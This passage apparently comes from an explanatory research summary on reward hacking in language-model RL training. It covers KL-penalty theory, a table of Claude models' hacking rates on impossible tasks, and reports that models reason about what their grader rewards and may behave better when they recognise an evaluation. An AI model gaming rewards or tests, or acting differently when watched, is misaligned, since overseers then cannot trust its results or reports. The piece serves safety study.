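This distance is about 0.09 nats at t = 1,000 and less than 0.0002 nats at t = 1,000,000. It shrinks towards zero as t grows, but the policy still gains 10 points, and nearly all its responses are as good or bad as before. If extreme errors were exponentially rare, with a chance of e^(−t), the same change would require a distance of about 10 nats however large t became.

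Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's quality can grow without limit as the penalty weight decreases. However, they doubt the independence assumption. If a reward model overrates long answers, for example, length may affect both the error and the quality.

An adaptive weight wouldn't fix the heavy-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues consider a controller like Ziegler's, which holds the distance at a fixed target. They expect the policy's true quality to end near its starting level, because once the proxy reward is very high, the policy loses less reward by giving up quality than by hacking less often. They argue this from a simple model and don't prove it.

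In practice the danger may be limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for high-scoring strings of text. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the original and gain less than 0.03 points. Developers can also rule out heavy tails by capping the reward. The maximum reward in the programming exercises is 3.5 points, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but Qwen3-4B still learned to hack them.

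### What developers report about their own models

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe the training and give measurements of the finished model. Anthropic (2026) lists investigations of reward hacking as part of the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training*, an outside reading of 13 Anthropic cards up to April 2026, describes the company repeatedly using its best current model to monitor the next one's training rollouts.

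The description covers procedure and doesn't establish that a penalty was in use, or that it worked. A developer that flags hacks may use the flags to repair an exercise or screen rollouts instead of penalising the hacks.

The measurements concern how often a finished model hacks. *Reward Hacking*, a set of outside notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on tasks with no honest solution.

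| Impossible task | Instruction against hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every row. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one remedy. Showing that a penalty reduced hacking would require a matched run of the same model without the penalty.

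As *Steering RL Training* notes, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a penalty with perfect labels kept a large model's reward hacking from developing into broader misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists preventing hacking, varied safety training and inoculation as three remedies that worked in that study. Perfect labels made the penalty's test much easier than ordinary training, where detectors make mistakes.

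Even a directly measured hacking rate may be too low. On OpenAI's alignment blog, Højmark and colleagues report that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, without special prompting. Their sources include the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and a preview of GPT-5.6. A model that recognises an evaluation may behave better there than in ordinary use, so developers also need to sample its work on tasks that don't look like tests.
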